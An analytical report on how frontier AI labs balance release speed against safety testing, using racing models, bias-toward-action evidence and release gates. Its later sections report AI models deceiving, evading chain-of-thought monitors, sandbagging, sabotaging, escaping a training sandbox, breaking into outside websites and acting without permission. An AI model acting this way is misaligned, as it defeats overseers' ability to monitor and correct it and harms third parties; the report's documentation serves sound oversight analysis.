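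| Danger of racing | What companies do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and can't keep to the speed of safety research |
| λ between the two limits | They may race, or may keep to the speed of safety research |
| λ above (1 − g)α | They can keep to that speed, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both companies would be better off slowing down, but neither can make that happen alone if the other is determined to race. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. At nine-tenths of top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

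Cooperation is harder if companies can hide models they are using internally, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. In the middle range, companies keep to the safe speed only if new models become visible soon enough. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, so a rival that sees only public releases may not know whether a company has slowed down.

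*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint might achieve. In its model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab slows to the common pace, the others slow down somewhat, but risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three.

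In Gan's model, competition also helps explain why racing labs are so reluctant to wait. At the racing speed, each month of delay would cut the total danger by 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A lab that cared only about getting its reward sooner and about its own share of the danger would accept a month's delay for a cut of 0.0075. Competition for the prize accounts for the rest. But Gan chose the strength of that competition to produce the racing speed he had assumed, and took the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't measure real labs.

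Together, these models support a weaker version of Tan's third premise. One lab's restraint may do little if its rivals can't see it or are determined to go ahead, but it can do much more if they can see it and the danger is great enough that they would rather stop too.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

A lab that holds back a model because it is dangerous may want to warn people about the danger. Rivals also learn from the warning that the lab has a powerful model. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, alerted defenders to serious software flaws and showed competitors that a model could find them.

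Ding models this problem with two labs. The first finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. The second sees only whether a warning appears, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. A warning makes speeding up look riskier, but it also suggests that the first lab has made progress and is ahead.

Suppose 60% of labs with such evidence are well advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks the lab that published is at least 50% likely to be one of them. If every lab published its evidence, the rival would always speed up. But advanced labs have more to lose from being chased, so they stay silent more often. With one set of costs that fits the model, 20% of advanced labs and 30% of the others publish. Exactly half of all warnings then come from advanced labs, which puts the rival right at its threshold, and it speeds up after a warning half the time.

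Warnings can still make everyone safer. If the first lab gains nothing from publishing except a lower chance of a shared accident, it will publish only when the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Payments for reporting can encourage some warnings that do more to speed up rivals than to help defenders.

This seems to conflict with *Racing to Ruin*, in which a visible stop persuades the rival to stop. The results differ because the rival in that paper learns that the other company will go no further, while the rival in Ding's model learns that the other lab is probably ahead but still within reach, but not whether it will slow down. A lab that announces a delay may need to show that it has actually held back, since rivals could otherwise hurry when they learn that it has something worth holding back.

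The Mythos case is not enough to determine which effect is stronger. OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had begun in February. Ding notes that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. Anthropic also published benchmark results, so rivals could learn about the model's abilities directly.

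### Why a routine update is a different kind of race

Most of these models describe a race that ends in an enormous prize or a catastrophe. Routine chatbot updates differ from such races in ways that usually strengthen the case for waiting.

A lab that launches second still keeps most of its customers. In Tan's example, if the second player gets nothing, a player wants to go first once the prize exceeds 12.5. If the second player gets 40% of the prize, the threshold rises to 62.5, and if the players split the prize equally, neither gains by going first.

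The harm from a bad update also falls mostly on the users of the lab that releases it. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, the people exposed to it were mostly ChatGPT users. A lab that holds back such an update protects its own users whatever its rivals do. The harm doesn't affect both labs' payoffs equally, so it doesn't cancel out when the two are compared.

Tan's argument fits better when an update gives people a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software. An attacker can use whichever model is available, and the victims may never have used either lab's model. Even then, the cancellation is only partial if the lab that releases the model faces lawsuits or loses customers when someone misuses it.

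Labs also compete across many updates. A lab that launches one update a month late can be first with the next, although the lab that launched first may gain money and users that help it build its next model. The RAND report considers repeated choices about whether to accelerate and finds that restraint is easier to sustain when the race is likely to continue and both sides earn more at the normal pace than when both accelerate. Each side can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does.

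The case for labs agreeing to release updates slowly is weaker for ordinary improvements. Customers usually benefit when labs compete to fix faults and make models more useful, so such an agreement could leave them worse off. The case is stronger when faster releases would expose people outside the market to serious harm.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic justify responding to rivals

Both companies have written competition into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, to allow it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other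 developer's.

The argument for this clause is that safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere.

But each lab could treat the last release as its starting point. If several labs relax their safeguards in turn, the total increase in risk could be large even if no single change raises it meaningfully. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because the rival can lower its standards again. OpenAI would also be judging whether its own changes are justified, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. And a rival's release doesn't justify relaxing checks for faults specific to OpenAI's own model, such as flattery.

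Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. That commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. This argument combines something close to Tan's third premise with the belief that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

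Chris Painter of METR worried that without a clear point at which the company must stop, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. *Racing to Ruin* suggests another objection, which is that one company's stop can influence another only if the other expects it to last. A public commitment made before the danger arrives is one way to create that expectation. Gan's results are more favorable to Anthropic, since the rivals in his analysis slow down only partly when one lab does, though a pause would still be of some use.

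Anthropic's leaders have continued to support slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for AI development to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support. These statements are what one would expect from companies in a coordination game, though a company risks little by supporting a pause that depends on everyone else.

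Those companies have not yet agreed on how fast to develop AI. In late September 2026, five big AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In his model, it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

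Anthropic's argument is about stopping the development of more powerful models, which could make a lab lose its place among the leaders. Holding back one finished update for a month sets a lab back much less, because it can keep training the update's successor and studying its most advanced models. To justify skipping even the weaker tests in the worked example, a lab would need to show that rivals would take more than 14 of the update's 100 during that month.

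## Bias toward action: what release histories show

A lab has a *bias toward action* only if it ships an update when its own evidence and aims favour waiting. A lab that launches early because rivals would otherwise take much of the benefit is not making a mistake. In the worked example, waiting a month for perfect tests is worth 81 and shipping today is worth 40. A lab that accepted those figures and shipped anyway would be biased, and would be 41 worse off on average.

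Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, writes that the largest technology companies spent two years with "one reflex", to put generative AI into every product and ship it fast. Speed alone doesn't establish a bias toward action, because companies can launch the same product for other reasons.

### Haste that is not a bias

Waiting sometimes loses more than it gains. If a month's delay would lose more than 56 of the update's 100 units of value, the lab should ship today, even if perfect test results would arrive at the end of the month.

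A lab may also ship early because other people bear most of the harm. In the worked example, a lab that counts only its own share of the loss gains almost nothing by waiting. If the wait were slightly longer, the lab would ship immediately, and that would be the right choice given its own aims. Making the lab pay for the harm would therefore change its decision in a way that improving its judgement would not.

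A taste for risk is a less plausible explanation. A manager would prefer shipping in the worked example only if they cared at least a ninth as much about gaining 100 instead of 90 as about losing 500 instead of nothing, and few people who run a company would say they do.

Overconfidence is harder to classify. Managers may believe that the chance of a fault is 1% when the lab's tests and staff point to 10%. They are then acting on their beliefs but against their evidence, so overconfidence counts as a bias here.

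A mild bias changes only close decisions. If managers feel an urge to launch that is worth 10 to them on the same scale, they will still wait when tests are perfect, because waiting is better by 41. When tests catch half of all faults, waiting is better by only 12, so an urge slightly stronger than 10 would lead them to ship. They would lose at most 12 each time, but a lab that made this mistake with six updates a year would lose about 70.

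### Signs that outsiders could look for

The most direct sign of a bias toward action is a warning that managers override on weak grounds, because it shows some of what the lab knew. How much it shows depends on how often staff object. If 10% of updates are faulty, and testers object to half of those and to 5% of sound updates, an objection raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 53%. If they instead object to a third of sound updates, an objection raises the chance only to 14%, and managers may be right to override it.

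Of the public cases, OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 best fits a bias toward action. Its managers set aside testers' doubts because users liked the model, but users' approval is weak evidence that a model isn't flattering them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many earlier objections managers had accepted, or how many had proved groundless.

Cutting back on testing as models become more dangerous would be another sign of bias toward action. Suppose, as before, that each month-long test catches half of the remaining faults and blocks 5% of sound updates. The best plan is then two months of testing if a fault would do 500 units of harm, and three months if it would do 1,000.

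Faster tests complicate the comparison because outsiders usually learn only how long the testing took. If a fault would do 1,000 worth of harm but engineers could run each test in a quarter of the time, the best plan would be four tests in one month. The lab would test twice as thoroughly as in the first case, in half the time.

Outsiders can compare how many launches a lab regrets with how many delays it regrets. A lab that regrets many launches and few delays would seem to be shipping too early, provided regretted delays are as easy to see as regretted launches.

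### Why people act too soon, or too late

Psychologists and economists have found that people sometimes act when they would do better to do nothing. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. Goalkeepers dived to one side on 94% of the kicks, although they saved only about 13% when they dived, compared with a third when they stayed in the centre.

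Bar-Eli and colleagues think goalkeepers dive because everyone expects them to, so conceding a goal feels worse after standing still. The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 18 kicks and saved six of them. Kickers would also aim at the centre less often if goalkeepers stood there more.

Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, surveyed people about hypothetical environmental choices. When respondents could help only one of two sites, they tended to improve one rather than stop the other from getting worse. Patt and Zeckhauser suggest that people like to help bring about gains. Staff at a lab may similarly get more credit for a popular feature than for preventing a fault that users never saw. But the respondents had nothing at stake, so the survey can't establish how strongly the preference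 would affect a decision with real consequences for them.

*Learning to Wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) studies a problem closer to an AI lab's. Participants in this laboratory experiment watched the value of an investment move up and down at random and chose when to pay a fixed cost for it. They could not reverse the choice, and the opportunity could disappear at any moment. As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the best policy was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin.

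When the best margin was small, participants invested at about the right time. When it was larger, they invested too early on average but moved close to the best policy by the last 20 rounds. They reacted reliably to losses from investing too early and, on average, less strongly to missed opportunities.

A lab's managers may not learn patience from a few bad launches as readily as the participants did from the experiment. The participants played many rounds of the same game and soon saw how each one ended. A lab makes only a few large releases a year, each different from the last, and may not find out for months whether one did harm.

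Other experiments found a bias toward inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself be fatal. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, a tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. A lab with this bias would hold back an update that prevented more harm than it caused.

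*Status quo bias* is a preference for whatever is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that people chose an option more often when the question described it as the existing arrangement. Zeckhauser also helped to document the opposite bias, a bias toward action.

Studies of regret suggest that whether people regret action or inaction more depends on what happened before. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who had each missed out on $1,200, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. About nine in ten people thought the investor who had switched would feel worse. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) found the reverse when things had already gone badly. People expected a football coach whose team had lost its previous match to regret a second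 defeat more if he had left the lineup unchanged.

On this account, people lean towards whatever others expect of them. A lab may feel it has to launch something after losing customers to a better model, or hold back after a public accident. None of these experiments studied companies, where one team may want to launch and another may have the job of objecting, so they can't show which way a given lab leans.

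### How fast the labs release

The labs' own announcements give the dates of their main model generations.

| Lab | Generations | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 29, 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), public version of Mythos (June 2026) | 8, 14, 13 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), Gemini 2.0 (December 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 12, 11 |

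Only OpenAI's generations have come much faster, though the first interval between them included several important models, such as GPT-4o and o3. Smaller releases have become more common. OpenAI released six numbered versions between GPT-5 and GPT-6, or a new version about every eight weeks. Anthropic updated Claude Opus 4 four times in its first eleven months.

Frequent releases are compatible with good judgement. Smaller updates are often easier to check and reverse, and a lab whose tests have become faster should release more often. The time labs spend on testing is better evidence of a bias toward action than how often they release, but they rarely publish it.

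### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. That time included further training as well as tests, so the company spent less than six months waiting solely to learn more.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its main tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

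The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that year that staff had only nine days for the tests, and that a later analysis put the model above OpenAI's limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated persuasiveness as a medium risk, which the company's rules allowed. The accounts conflict on whether the model should have passed. If the reporting about the party is right, managers had nearly decided before the results arrived, and a test has no value once the decision is made.

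In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to assess o3. One told the newspaper that this was a time to be "more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If so, a few days of testing would have missed them, unless the tests had since improved a great deal.

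The complaints also covered the quality of the tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the *Financial Times* found that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to see whether they could help with misuse such as making biological weapons. A former employee criticised OpenAI's practice of testing *checkpoints*, intermediate versions of a model still in development.

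OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The efficiency argument could be correct, as the four quick tests in the example above illustrate, but it applies best to tests that a computer can run and score. It doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning, which concerned tests that OpenAI had not run on its newest models.

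Later testing periods did not shorten steadily. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the shortest periods are not unique to OpenAI. Google is harder to compare because it has disclosed less. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later.

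### Delays and withdrawals since 2023

The table lists public cases in which one of the three labs held something back or withdrew it.

| Date | Lab | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google | Paused Gemini's pictures of people after three weeks | Inaccurate and offensive images |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Postponed ChatGPT's new voice mode by a month | Refusals and capacity needed work |
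| April 2025 | OpenAI | Withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days | Flattery |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI | Postponed its open-weight model twice | More safety tests, the second time |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public | Hacking abilities |
| July 2026 | Google | Withdrew an AI feature in Google Earth after a day | Public backlash |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Slowed the release of Astra | Hacking abilities |
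| September 2026 | OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission |

The five delays and three withdrawals in these release histories suggest that the companies do not always ship. OpenAI said the GPT-4o launch was the wrong call, and Google said its image generator had got things wrong, but neither company, nor Anthropic, appears to have called any of these delays a mistake.

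The mistake behind these withdrawals may have been skipping a staged release rather than refusing a long delay. Stan reports that Google Earth's feature lasted a day and that a photo tool on Meta's Instagram lasted a week. A fault that provokes a backlash within a day is easy to detect once people have the product, so a lab could probably have found it by giving the feature to 1% of users first.

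Whether it was reasonable to launch a feature to everyone depends on how much of the harm a withdrawal could prevent. Pulling a trivial feature after a day might prevent nearly all of it, so a full launch may have been reasonable. But offensive pictures stay in circulation after the company switches off the tool that made them.

### Astra's delay and OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer and autumn of 2026 is the most detailed evidence against the bias. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a safer way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

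On August 7 OpenAI warned about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out the "Critical" level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and expanded its safety testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

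OpenAI delayed its Astra model but intended to release it eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that the delay might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

On August 18 OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, describing it in the past tense. The largest planned training run stayed on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads had not yet met the new standard.

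OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and acknowledged that these measures were very expensive and delayed its research. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went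 after forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. Some organisations in a restricted programme got it first, and paying customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this was less reliable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI still released Astra because it broke security rules less often overall and the company had added monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

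OpenAI paused training again later that month. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and someone took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

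OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new run with better alignment. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws unknown to OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company fixed them and resumed training on October 1. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool.

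During that second pause, OpenAI also decided against releasing a finished update. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was better than its predecessor at writing and at completing long tasks alone. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI chose to concentrate on making future models safer.

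### Whether Astra counts against the bias

OpenAI spent August strengthening its safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which shows that it does not always ship as soon as it can. It waited despite pressure from competitors. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) remarks that the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out.

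The delay also changed what OpenAI released. In early August the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level, and by September it had established that Astra did. It had also improved the model's refusals and limited access to its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI was mostly building safeguards rather than waiting for a test result, so the case resembles what Adner and Levinthal call "act and see" more than a pure option to wait.

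OpenAI's August delay was partly due to a rule. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's own framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. A lab can lean strongly towards launching and still stop when a written commitment requires it to, so the delay is better evidence that OpenAI followed its rule than that it had no bias towards launching.

OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. It was facing a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face attack, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also courting customers for defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune (2026) describes as a critical source of revenue, so it may have gained commercially from looking careful. These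 motives make the delay a poor guide to how OpenAI would behave when it had fewer reasons to slow down, though they don't make the delay itself biased or unbiased.

Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. The companies' different conclusions could mean that Anthropic had better safeguards or a stronger inclination to continue, but they aren't enough to tell which.

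It is less clear whether OpenAI should have waited beyond September 3. The fall in monitorability suggested that the company's main way of catching other faults was becoming less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that weekend that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". He added that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

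Pachocki was writing about the pace of training, and he also argued that smarter models were needed to build defences, so this may not have been a warning that the company overrode. The worst monitoring results came from tests in which staff told Astra to evade the monitors, and OpenAI had no sign that another month would restore its ability to read the model's reasoning. If waiting would not have reduced the danger, releasing the model with extra monitoring may have been better than waiting, although dropping it could have been better than either.

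OpenAI also revised its evidence after the launch. On September 9 it added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because staff had set up the test wrongly. Neither change implies that the release was a mistake, but a less hurried team might have caught the test error beforehand.

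The September 20 escape involved an internal research model, so it doesn't count as a regretted launch. It did show that OpenAI had resumed frontier training before its automatic shutdown worked reliably. That is evidence of haste in training, but the decision to train a model is separate from the decision to update a deployed one.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the stronger evidence against a bias toward updating. Managers held it back after researchers raised concerns, even though it was more capable. In April 2025, managers had set aside testers' doubts about a version that users liked. OpenAI may have learned from early losses, as the participants in *Learning to Wait* did.

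OpenAI probably gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 than it would have by holding back a new generation, though. New versions were arriving about every eight weeks, so the company could expect a replacement soon. The decision also became public the day before executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House and OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to open. Even a lab biased toward action might have held back an update that week.

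The two cases also differ in the kind of fault. OpenAI had measurements of GPT-6.1's deception, and in the autumn of 2026 the public was watching for agents that exceeded their instructions. In April 2025 the evidence was a few testers' opinions about a model's tone, and nobody outside the company was asking about it. A bias toward action is more likely to survive when the warning is vague and the fault is not yet widely known.

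### Why the record makes labs look hasty

Public records make labs look biased toward action because outsiders can see failed launches but rarely see needless delays. Suppose a lab has 100 candidate updates, ten of them faulty, and tests each for two months, which is the best plan for an ordinary fault. It will release two or three of the faulty updates and, in hindsight, will have needlessly delayed or dropped all 90 sound ones.

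If outsiders hear about every faulty release but only one in 50 needless delays, they will count two or three faulty releases and about two needless delays. The lab will look slightly too eager to release, even though it chose the best policy available. A lab that shipped every candidate immediately would release ten faulty updates, so outsiders could tell the two labs apart if they knew how many candidates each had considered, but labs don't publish that number either.

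Some failures also stay hidden, which makes labs look more careful than they are. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website, but the authorities did not hear about it until September. Kahn reports that another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose the incident. Slow harms such as emotional dependence may never appear on any list of failed launches.

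Outsiders can learn more if a lab gives them access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters notes that the two organisations have not verified the fixes. Although a review like this can establish what a lab had overlooked, it doesn't show what managers believed when they approved a launch.

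To identify a bias in a particular launch, an investigator would need the estimates staff made before the decision, including the chance of a fault, the likely harm and the downsides of a delay. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update comes closest to providing these, since it describes what the tests measured, what the testers noticed and why managers went ahead. But the company and three of its employees disagree about whether anyone warned of flattery before the launch.

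## Rules set in advance for when to wait

A lab may know that waiting is worth more than shipping and still ship when the launch is near, because the drawbacks of delay are immediate while the harm from shipping is uncertain and comes later. The lab may also have created some of the pressure itself by announcing a launch date. In the worked example, waiting a month for perfect tests is worth 81 and shipping today is worth 40. If missing an announced date would lose the lab 45 in cancelled contracts and embarrassment, waiting is worth only 36. The lab should then ship, but it would have done better not to announce the date.

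In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in work on economic policy. The plan that is best at the outset may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. They favoured following rules over deciding afresh each time. For a lab, the obvious rule is a *release gate*, a condition set in advance that an update must meet before it ships.

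### What a rule gains and gives up

Suppose some of a lab's updates are risky, with a 10% chance of a fault, and the rest are routine, with a 1% chance. The lab should hold the risky ones for a month of perfect tests and ship the routine ones at once. But under pressure, managers ship half of the risky updates untested, losing an average of 41 on each compared with waiting. A rule that every update must wait a month would prevent this, but it would also reduce the value of each routine update from 94 to 89.1. The rule is worthwhile if more than about 19% of updates are risky.

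A gate that depends on the evidence can do better. With tests that catch half of the remaining faults each month and block 5% of sound updates, the best plan was two months of testing. The chance of a fault is 5.5% after one clean month and 3% after two. A gate that requires this chance to be below 4% therefore produces the same plan. Requiring it to be below 2% would force a third month and lower the expected value from 52.5 to 47.8.

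Even a well-chosen gate can go out of date. If a new rival raises the cost of delay from 10 a month to 20, the lab should ship after one month of tests, which is worth 43.4. But the 4% gate makes it wait a second month, which is worth 36.2. The lab loses 7.2 because it has given up its freedom to respond to news, which is what made waiting valuable.

The lab could write exceptions into the rule, such as a shorter wait when delay is unusually expensive. But each exception depends on an estimate, and managers who want to launch can find a reason to put the chance of a fault at 3% instead of 6%. The lab should therefore not let people who want the launch make the estimates.

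### Error budgets

Google's engineers decide in advance how often a service may fail. If their target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the remaining 0.1% is the error budget. The example policy in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) counts failures over the previous four weeks. Once a service exceeds its budget, the team stops releasing changes, except for urgent and security fixes, until the service meets its target again.

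Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, or 28 million in four weeks, and its budget for that period is 28,000 failures. Ordinary faults cause 400 failures a day, or 11,200 over the four weeks, which leaves 16,800. An update that makes 5% of requests fail would use up the rest of the budget in about eight hours. If engineers release the same update to only 1% of users, it would cause about 500 extra failures a day and take more than a month to use up the budget. The rule therefore gives teams a reason to release in stages.

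An error budget also limits excessive caution, because a team that has not used up its budget can keep releasing. Product managers and engineers agree on the budget before they consider any particular launch, so neither side can easily argue that this launch should be an exception.

An error budget works for faults that a computer can count. The flattering GPT-4o update would have used up none of it, because ChatGPT was still answering requests. A lab could set a separate budget for flattery, for example by having experts read 1,000 randomly chosen replies a week and stopping releases if more than ten are plainly sycophantic. But an error budget stops releases only after users experience the failures, so it offers little protection against a single fault that does permanent harm.

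### Changes approved beforehand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review for significant changes to approved medical software. A law passed in 2022 lets the agency approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's guidance for AI products, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can make those changes without another review if it follows the approved plan.

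For example, a company might sell software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software for new scanners if the new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

In the worked example, a three-month review with perfect tests would be worth 63, while a one-month test that the regulator had already approved would be worth 81. With the shorter test, the lab keeps the benefit of testing and avoids much of the delay.

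This approach depends on the lab knowing in advance what an update will change. That is feasible for a prompt, a setting or a filter, but much harder for a retrained chatbot, whose answers may change on every subject. A lab could still specify which tests any retrained model must pass, but those tests would miss faults nobody had thought of.

### OpenAI's gates and who can open them

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

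The gate therefore leaves a good deal to judgement, because "sufficiently" doesn't set a numerical threshold. This discretion allows OpenAI to respond to unexpected evidence. But the leaders who rule on the safeguards also have commercial reasons to launch, so discretion exposes their decision to some of the pressure that a rule is supposed to exclude.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. If a safety case is required, staff must explain why the evidence is good enough before a model goes ahead, whereas under an ordinary review it may go ahead because nobody has found a serious fault. When testers said that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt off, managers could set the warning aside because no test confirmed it. If they had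 needed a safety case that covered the model's tone, the lack of a test for flattery would have been a reason to wait.

OpenAI has only partly adopted the idea. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. According to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider use by staff. A later rule extends this approach to public release by requiring a model to pass a safety review before each new stage.

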